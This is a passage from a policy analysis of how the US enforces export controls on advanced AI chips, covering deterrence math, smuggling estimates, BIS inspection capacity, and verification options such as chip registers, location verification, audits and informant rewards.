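Suppose a seller diverts servers worth V and makes a profit of mV, where m is its profit margin. If nobody catches it, it keeps mV. If BIS catches it and imposes the maximum, the seller loses its profit and pays 2V. When the chance of being caught is p, the expected gain is

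(1 − p)mV − 2pV,

which falls below zero when p is greater than m/(m + 2). If the seller keeps its profit even after being caught, the threshold is slightly higher, at m/2.

| Profit margin | Chance of being caught at which diversion stops paying |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4.8% |
| 20% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 100% | 33% |

On these assumptions, random visits that miss half of all violations would catch a given diverter 5 percent of the time and deter only sellers with margins below about 10 percent. Visits from the shortlist would deter sellers with margins of up to 50 percent, if those sellers faced the average 20 percent risk of being caught. Neither would deter a smuggler that can charge Chinese buyers double its costs.

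In this calculation, p has to be the probability of being caught and fined the maximum. If visits expose 20 percent of diverters but BIS fully penalizes only half of them, p is 10 percent, which deters diversion only at margins up to about 22 percent. BIS did impose the maximum fine on Applied Materials, but that case had a paper trail that few smugglers would leave.

BIS can fine an exporter without proving that it knew it was breaking the rules, and the Senate staff note that knowledge mainly affects the size of the penalty. But a catch-all control requires a license only if the exporter has knowledge, so a visit that proves the buyer diverted the chips may still lead to no fine for the seller.

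The buyer may be hard to fine as well. A shell company with no assets can't pay a fine of twice the servers' value, so it loses only the profit. Without the fine, the formula becomes m/m, or 1, so nothing short of certain detection would deter the company.

Prison, blacklisting and other penalties can make diversion unattractive at a much lower risk of being caught. Suppose that being caught also costs the seller L times the value of the deal, for example because BIS bans it from exporting and it loses its honest business. The threshold then falls to m/(m + 2 + L). For a seller with a 50 percent margin and an L of 5, it is 6.7 percent instead of 20 percent. A large server maker has a lot of honest business to lose, but L is close to zero for a company created for one deal because it has no other business.

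Prison affects people who wouldn't be hurt by the company's losses. The defendants in the Super Micro case face up to 20 years if convicted, and an executive might refuse to take even a 1 percent risk of that. BIS's investigations led to 65 criminal convictions and 2,668 months of imprisonment in fiscal 2025. But these totals include cases of smuggling guns to Mexico and aircraft parts to Venezuela, so they are a poor measure of the risk to a chip smuggler. People in countries that won't extradite them may face almost no risk as long as they stay at home.

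The government can use the Entity List to punish a foreign buyer without a trial, but the threat works only if the buyer expects the government to carry it out. BIS added nobody to the list for more than a year after October 9, 2025, according to CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*. It ended the pause by listing Megaspeed in November 2026. A company that saw Megaspeed buy chips for years before being listed might reasonably conclude that it had plenty of time to do the same.

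### How many chips reach China illegally?

Smuggling is evidently still profitable for some people. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, estimated in April 2026 that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Their computing power would equal about a quarter of what China got from legal purchases and its own factories. The upper figure is more than five times the lower one, so the estimate is better evidence that smuggling is extensive than of its exact scale.

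Other figures cover single networks or single methods, so they should come out lower.

| Source | Estimate | What it is based on | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Information | At least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips since 2023 | People close to Alice Huang | Everyone except companies linked to Huang |
| Prosecutors in the Super Micro case | $2.5 billion of servers | A criminal investigation, not yet tested at trial | All other schemes |
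| C4ADS | $13.4 million of chips, 2023 to 2025 | 50 shipments in trade records | Shipments with false or missing records |

Megaspeed's imports cost about $34,000 per chip. At that price, $7.5 billion would buy about 220,000 chips, three-quarters of Epoch's lower figure. If The Information's sources are right, everyone else would account for only a quarter of that figure. But Epoch's and The Information's figures cover different periods, and The Information counts chips that ended up with Chinese companies, which might include chips they use outside China.

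CBS News also mentions a November 2026 paper by a former OpenAI researcher, who claims to have found forensic evidence that leading Chinese models were trained on banned Nvidia chips. Such evidence could show that Chinese developers had access to the chips but not, by itself, how many they had or whether they rented them abroad.

Epoch's range implies that 145,000 to 800,000 chips are smuggled a year, or about 18,000 to 100,000 eight-chip servers. In the Singapore case against Shi Bingzhe, two companies bought 917 servers in 41 transactions, an average of 22 each. If smuggling deals were typically that size, inspectors would have to find roughly 800 to 4,500 a year.

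BIS made 1,786 post-shipment verifications in fiscal 2025, covering all products and all countries. If the number of illegal chip deals is at the low end of the estimated range, that is more than enough visits to check every deal, provided BIS knew where to go and did nothing else. At the high end, BIS couldn't visit them all even if it knew where each one was. The average deal size behind these estimates comes from one case, which is a weak basis, and a few deals as large as Megaspeed's order of 440 Blackwell systems would lower the estimated number of deals considerably.

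### Would more inspectors be enough?

Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* that enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and argued that the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger." The budget request is more modest and would slightly more than double the number of enforcement positions. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027* adds that 57 of the new positions would go to people who generate leads and help prosecute cases, which should improve targeting as well as increase the number of visits.

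Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, also supports the increase. Its *FY27 BIS PBR Funding Letter* (2026) argues that smuggling through shell companies calls for more officers on the ground and better computer systems. BIS officials told the Senate staff that they would make significantly more checks if they could hire more officers.

Past figures suggest that more officers would make more checks. Between fiscal 2013 and 2023, annual end-use checks rose by 46 percent, from 1,033 to 1,509, and enforcement positions grew by about the same proportion. In June 2025 BIS had 12 export control officers abroad and hoped to have 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). If those 12 made all of the roughly 1,620 visits that officers completed in fiscal 2025, they averaged about 135 each. At that rate, 65 officers could make almost 8,800 visits a year.

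These visits would be cheap compared with the goods. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* reports that the request includes $151.9 million for 290 agents and about 40 more officers abroad, or roughly $460,000 per person. Even if an officer abroad cost $1 million a year, making 135 visits in that year would bring the cost to about $7,400 per visit, less than 3 percent of the price of one server. Careful visits to data centers would take longer, but a visit that took ten times as long would still cost less than one server.

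Lutnick told Congress that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). BIS counted $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in 2025, well above the $122 million that its enforcement unit received for fiscal 2026. But the 2024 total was only $16 million, and a single company, Cadence, accounted for $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties in 2025. Because the totals depend so much on a few large cases, they don't show how much another hundred agents would bring in. If more agents deterred more smugglers, fines might fall.

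The main objection to relying on more inspectors is that the catch-all duty can grow faster than any inspectorate. An operator can sign a new rental contract in an afternoon, and under the November 2026 rule that contract can be enough to require a license. Few supporters of the budget request claim that more inspectors would solve the whole problem.

Suppose the 500 data centers in the earlier example have 20 tenants each and replace a quarter of them every year. Inspectors would have 10,000 tenants to examine, plus 2,500 new ones every year, all with their own owners and clients. With five times as many officers, BIS could make 250 visits a year instead of 50 and reach each data center every two years on average. In that time, operators would have signed about 5,000 new tenants.

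Official figures for the past decade also show that the workload grew faster than the number of checks. Exports that require a BIS license increased by about 126 percent from 2014, according to figures BIS gave the Senate staff. BIS added 465 parties to the Entity List in 2023, up from 185 in 2013. License applications grew by 53 percent over the same ten years, closer to the growth in checks, and have fallen since. None of these figures measures the catch-all duty directly, because companies file no application for unlicensed sales.

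Hiring more inspectors would help most with checking whether chips are still where they should be. A few hundred careful visits a year might cover a large share of the hardware in the riskiest countries. Extra visits would reveal much less about who uses the chips. In the formula, hiring raises n, the number of sites that officials visit, but not the share of violations that a visit exposes. If that share is close to zero for remote access through an intermediary, five times as many visits would still find almost none of these violations.

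Local inspectors could add capacity, since they don't have to fly in or ask another government for permission. But several Southeast Asian regulators lack the expertise and resources to trace company ownership and monitor fast-growing data centers, according to Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War*. Local inspectors would also enforce their own countries' laws, which may not restrict the same customers as the exporting country's controls.

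Visits also achieve little if nobody acts on the findings. A former Commerce employee told CBS News that BIS's officers had found suspicious activity at Southeast Asian sites that had received Nvidia chips, and that the department's leaders did nothing. The source is anonymous, and Commerce didn't respond to CBS, so the account is hard to assess. If it is accurate, another 40 officers would not have solved the problem at those sites, because the department's leaders weren't acting on what officers had already found.

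Nobody has worked out how many inspectors the duty would require. GAO found that BIS had not made a long-term plan for its whole workforce since 2016 and couldn't show how it had calculated the number of positions it asked Congress for. In June 2025, BIS accepted GAO's recommendation to develop such a plan. Nine months later, it rejected the inspector general's recommendation to assess how many high-risk shipments it should check.

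## Which changes would make the duty easier to check?

Governments, companies and researchers have suggested many ways to make catch-all controls on AI chips easier to check. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Avellar (2026) distinguishes checks on where a chip is, who uses it and what they use it for. Most of the measures below check location, the easiest of the three to verify.

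| Measure | What officials could check | What would stay hidden | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| License by country, with reports on exempt buyers | Whether each shipment has a license or a report | What happens after delivery | Law for five more countries |
| Chip register with random stock checks | Who last declared a chip, and whether it is there | Remote customers | Proposed |
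| Location verification | Roughly where a working chip is | Remote customers; chips that are switched off | Nvidia requires it of some customers; bill pending |
| Disclosure to the host government | How many chips entered the country and who holds them | Most remote customers | Malaysia is drafting a law |
| Independent audits | Tenants' names, contracts and payments | Whom the tenants work for | Voluntary |
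| Rewards for informants | What insiders knew | Schemes whose insiders stay silent | Passed by the Senate, not law |
| Automated selection | Which shipments look unusual | Shipments with convincing records | BIS is working on tools |

### Licenses by country

Since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed a license to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. An auditor can therefore match shipments to licenses instead of trying to work out what the seller suspected about the buyer.

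BIS chose these countries because of their "higher-than-normal risk of diversion," according to The Vanguard USA (2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told ChinaTalk in *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* that the four Southeast Asian countries were among the eight largest importers of AI chips relative to the size of their economies. Some of that demand is legitimate, since the region is also having a data center boom.

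Buyers with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the exporter reports each sale by the first business day of the following month. National Law Review lists the required details, which include the product name, the transaction date and any additional end users. A shipment with neither a license nor a report is a violation or an error. The list doesn't include serial numbers, so an officer who later visits the buyer can compare totals but can't tell which servers a report covers.

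A license doesn't show what happens to the chips after delivery unless BIS attaches conditions to it. BIS previously made one kind of preapproval for foreign data centers depend on the applicant's ability to verify that chips had stayed in the country, according to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*. The November 2026 rule abolished that preapproval along with the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule, so BIS would now have to put similar conditions into individual licenses.

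The main drawback is delay. According to The Rakyat Post, Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to pause server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries, and law-abiding data center operators there must now wait for BIS, which has lost almost a fifth of its staff. Chinese companies can also look for chips elsewhere. BIS can add more countries to the list, but ChinaTalk points out that these companies could rent chips in Northern Virginia without any export taking place.

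### A register of chips

In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed that BIS require notice of every export, re-export and ownership transfer of a controlled AI chip (CNAS (2025) argues that BIS already has the authority). These notices could feed a register that works like this:

1. The manufacturer records each chip's identifier and model, and the server maker links the chips to a server's serial number.
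2. Each seller reports the buyer and the delivery address, and the buyer confirms them.
3. The owner reports any later sale, move or scrapping.
4. Inspectors pick serial numbers at random from the owner's entries and ask to see those machines.

Suppose a company has registered 17,000 servers, about as many as Megaspeed's imports would fill. If it takes five minutes to find and identify a server, one inspector would need about 177 working days to check them all, but five hours to check 60. As with an exporter's files, if 5 percent of the servers have a problem, a random sample of 60 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them.

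A missing server is much easier to recognize than a false end-use statement. The inspector should choose the serial numbers on arrival, so that the company can't bring back only the machines that will be checked. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) makes a similar point about the bill, which mentions only "periodic" audits. The objection doesn't depend on legal experience, which Rehman disclaims. BIS needs the host government's cooperation, so surprise visits may be hard to arrange unless buyers agree to them in advance as a condition of sale.

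Inspectors would also have to read the chips' identifiers electronically. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* warns that companies can pass an inspection by displaying replica servers that don't work, and a label on the case doesn't show which chips are inside.

A register would also help officials trace a chip that turned up in the wrong place. Reporters needed Gigabyte's sales records to connect a rack in Shanghai to Malaysia. With a register, officials could look up the last declared owner themselves. That owner might be a shell company that no longer exists, but the previous entry would show its supplier.

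Server makers already keep serial numbers for warranties, so the first entries in a government database would be cheap. Later entries would cost more because small resellers and secondhand buyers would also have to report. Companies might also object to the database because it would list their customers, information that would be valuable to competitors and hackers.

### How location verification works

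Stock checks require someone to travel to the site, but location verification replaces most of these trips with a measurement over the internet. The usual method, described in El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026), times signals between the chip and reference servers in different parts of the world.

A reference server in Singapore sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The server checks the signature to confirm which chip answered, and measures how long the answer took. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip's greatest possible distance in kilometers is

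d = 200 × t / 2.

If a chip answers a signal from Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is within 1,000 kilometers of Singapore. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometers away, so a round trip over fiber-optic cable would take at least 38 milliseconds. Even at the speed of light in empty space, it would take about 25 milliseconds.

A chip's operator can delay its reply to a server but can't speed it up. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip isn't in Shanghai, while a slow one could mean diversion or just a bad connection. The test is harder to pass near a border. Hanoi is only about 140 kilometers from China, so a chip there would have to reply to a server in the same city within about 1.4 milliseconds to prove that it was still in Vietnam.

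The secret key is another weak point. Someone who extracted it could use a small computer in Johor to answer for a chip in Shanghai. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by physical features of the hardware instead. Their method recognized chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

A chip in a crate can't respond to a remote check. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that American authorities have secretly put tracking devices in some high-risk shipments, but these devices can't cover every delivery. A register of chips would help because officials would know which chips should be responding and could send inspectors to look for those that aren't.

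Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared the costs and benefits of signal timing and physical inspections. It found that timing was more cost-effective and recommended combining it with a few inspections.

Nvidia already offers a free service called Fleet Intelligence, which runs a program on each server to monitor its chips. The chips sign measurements of their own configuration, and Nvidia compares these with the expected values, so a replica should fail the test. This signed check works only on the Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin generations, not the H100 or H200. An Nvidia official said in TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* that operators can estimate a chip's location from communication delays to Nvidia's servers.

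On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require its Fleet Intelligence tool for "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that specialize in renting out AI computing power. They would use it to show BIS where their chips are. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips. For comparison, Megaspeed alone imported 136,000. Nvidia has disclosed no penalties for refusing to install the tool, according to the same article, and TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that it hasn't given a timetable.

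A front company that sent its servers straight to Shanghai would have no reason to install the program, so for now it mainly provides evidence about companies that cooperate.

The **Chip Security Act** would make some form of verification compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). By December 4, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress has not yet passed, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

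The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips. Commerce could choose signal timing, site audits or sworn statements from companies, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). The law's effect would depend heavily on that choice, because a sworn statement would add little to the end-use statements sellers already collect.

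The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing. Still, Nvidia is about to require tracking of its own customers, which makes it hard for the company to argue that tracking is infeasible.

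Buyers may also worry that the United States could use the feature to spy on them or disable their chips. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, which Nvidia denies building. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defense of the bill, points out that the text can't be read as requiring a kill switch. Without one, officials who find a diverted chip can't turn it off, which limits enforcement. Foster plans to propose a stricter system next year that would require advanced chips to have a license to operate.

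### Why neither measure identifies a remote customer

Suppose a company in Shenzhen rents 200 servers in Johor through an intermediary in Singapore. The register correctly lists the data center's operator as the owner, and every chip responds to the reference server within two milliseconds.

The timing test measures only the connection between the chip and the reference server. The customer's data travels over a different connection. Even an inspector who could see that connection might not be able to identify the customer, because engineers in Shenzhen can log in through a computer in Singapore. Fleet Intelligence collects data about the machines, so it can show that the chips are busy but not who is paying for the work.

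Officials could add a tenant field to the register, but the operator would enter the name of the Singaporean intermediary. Still, if several operators named the same intermediary, BIS could add up the servers it rented from all of them, which no single operator could do.

### Disclosure to the host government

Malaysia plans to require data centers to report their electricity use and how many AI chips they import, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). Malaysia has approved 117 data center projects, and 55 of them are operating. The government expects to introduce the bill in 2027, and it would cover only chips under American export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026).

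Inspectors could take the number of chips a company had imported, subtract those it had lawfully re-exported or scrapped, and compare the result with what was on site. If a company had imported 8,000 chips and lawfully re-exported or scrapped none, but had only 5,000 in its data centers and warehouses, it would have to explain the other 3,000. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, already plans to use shipping manifests to look for re-exports, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. Without serial numbers, however, a company could pass off another company's chips as the missing ones.

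Power use is a much rougher check. Suppose an operator reports 1,000 eight-chip H100 servers, which could use up to 10.2 megawatts, but the site draws only 6 megawatts, excluding cooling. About 410 servers could be missing while the rest run at full power, or all 1,000 could be running at 59 percent of maximum power. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* calls it virtually impossible to count chips from electricity use alone. Power data would be more useful for spotting extreme cases, such as a site that imported thousands of chips and used almost no power for six months.

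Malaysia also plans to charge data centers for electricity capacity they reserve but don't use. This would make it more expensive to rent an empty hall as cover for importing chips, though it would also penalize honest companies whose construction is late.

Disclosure will reveal less about remote customers. The trade ministry says it doesn't yet have details of operators' customers in China. The analyst Royce Tan told The Straits Times that most operators have signed confidentiality agreements. He added that colocation providers, which rent space and power to companies with their own machines, may know little about who ultimately uses the chips.

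Malaysia has asked Nvidia to name its Malaysian buyers, and wants the United States to notify it of companies that plan to import chips. BIS's new license files and monthly reports should contain many of these names. If the two governments exchanged records, each could look for shipments missing from its own.

### Independent audits of data centers

An independent auditor could confidentially examine the operator's contracts, accounts and payments and tell the chip seller only whether the data center passed.

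The auditor could start by checking whether the known customers account for all of the computing. If a data center's contracts account for 90,000 server-hours in a month and its logs show 130,000 in use, someone used the other 40,000 without an obvious contract. It might have been the operator's own engineers or an undisclosed tenant, and payment and login records could help to tell which.

This check works best against hidden tenants. If a tenant had a proper contract but was secretly working for a company in Shenzhen, the check wouldn't expose it unless the audit extended to the tenant's own files. Some tenants would rather rent elsewhere than agree to that.

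Data centers can hire auditors now, but Avellar notes that BIS has no system for accrediting them. A data center that chooses and pays its own auditor might prefer one who asks few questions. BIS could reduce this problem by assigning auditors itself, or by repeating a random sample of audits and withdrawing accreditation from auditors who missed obvious violations. The audits would add to the price of computing, especially for small operators, but they would require fewer new government employees than official inspections.

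Auditors could do some of the work by video. Avellar warns that a company could stage the scene or fake the feed with AI, so a video tour is weaker evidence than a visit.

### Rewards for informants

An informant may know things that no inspector could find on site, such as who really directs a tenant or whether a sales manager knew where the servers were going. Evidence of what the manager knew is especially useful for catch-all controls, because the seller's duty depends on its knowledge.

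The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay informants 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected because of their information, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The maximum civil fine for an illegal $10 million sale is usually $20 million, so an informant could receive $2 million to $6 million. The Senate has passed the bill and sent it to the House.

Fines would fund the program, so a person who exposed a shell company might receive nothing if the company couldn't pay its fine. The bill also forbids employers to retaliate, but an employee of a Malaysian data center might find it hard to enforce that protection against a local employer.

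A large reward could also attract false accusations, including some from competitors. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report, and its agents already have heavy caseloads. If BIS interpreted "credible" loosely, agents could have to set aside stronger cases to meet the deadline.

### Automated selection of shipments

BIS specialists have mostly searched for suspicious shipments by hand. Software could compare far more records and flag combinations that a person would miss. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* describes signs that C4ADS found in trade data, including valuable shipments with no recorded weight or insurance and suspiciously round prices. A program could also have flagged a shipment to Shanghai that was labeled "storage chassis" but priced like AI servers.

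Suppose 100 of 10,000 shipments are diversions. The software flags 60 of these, along with 3 percent of the 9,900 honest shipments, or 297. About one in six flagged shipments is a diversion, so 100 visits chosen from the flagged group would reach about 17 diversions, compared with one if officials chose at random from all shipments. The software would miss the other 40 diversions, and if it was trained on past cases, it might keep missing others like them.

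Using software to choose inspections doesn't prove anything about an individual shipment. It can also only flag problems that show up in the records, so it would miss a server that reached its declared destination and then served an undeclared customer. But BIS already has much of the data, and companies have little reason to object, since choosing well would mean fewer inspections of honest firms.

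### Narrow duties and open duties

Most of these measures replace a question about the customer with something officials can count. But companies can design products and contracts to stay just below a precise limit. Nvidia's H20 fell just short of the published thresholds, so the government had to restrict it through a private notice. Nvidia also told its cloud partners to cap Chinese customers at 49 percent of new business, according to a Financial Times report cited by The Vanguard USA. BIS's test for a data center's primary remote user is more than 50 percent.

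If the rules permit 49 percent, a company that stops at 49 percent is complying rather than evading them. If that still gives Chinese companies too much computing power, the problem is the limit. But officials can take years to change a limit, while a company can redesign a contract in a week. An open duty has an advantage here because it can apply to arrangements nobody foresaw when writing the rules.

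The counterargument is that a catch-all duty that nobody can verify mainly deters careful firms. A large server maker with a compliance department may turn down a new Malaysian customer because it can't rule out a Chinese owner. A front company will sign the end-use statement and keep looking for a seller. If nine out of ten sellers refuse, it will need ten attempts on average to find one that agrees. The sellers that refused will have lost business without preventing the diversion.

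Deterring careful firms is more valuable than this reply implies. A few large companies make most AI chips and servers, so a smuggler needs to buy from one of them or from someone they supply. If these companies refuse, the smuggler has to pay more for fewer chips. If sellers also reported their refusals to BIS, the nine that turned the front company away would have given officials nine chances to identify it before the tenth sale.

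Verifiable measures can burden careful firms too. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that responsible American companies would bear most of the cost of location tracking while smugglers carried on much as before. This is a fair criticism of a voluntary tool, which smugglers can decline to install, but it is weaker against a compulsory register with random checks. If a smuggler stopped reporting, its servers would still be listed at an address where an inspector could ask to see them.

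Governments can combine different kinds of duty. For Malaysia, BIS now uses a license requirement to control shipments and keeps the catch-all for what happens afterward. The license requirement can stop a sale before anyone has proved what the seller knew, and the catch-all lets officials act against an operator that signs a restricted customer a year after the shipment.
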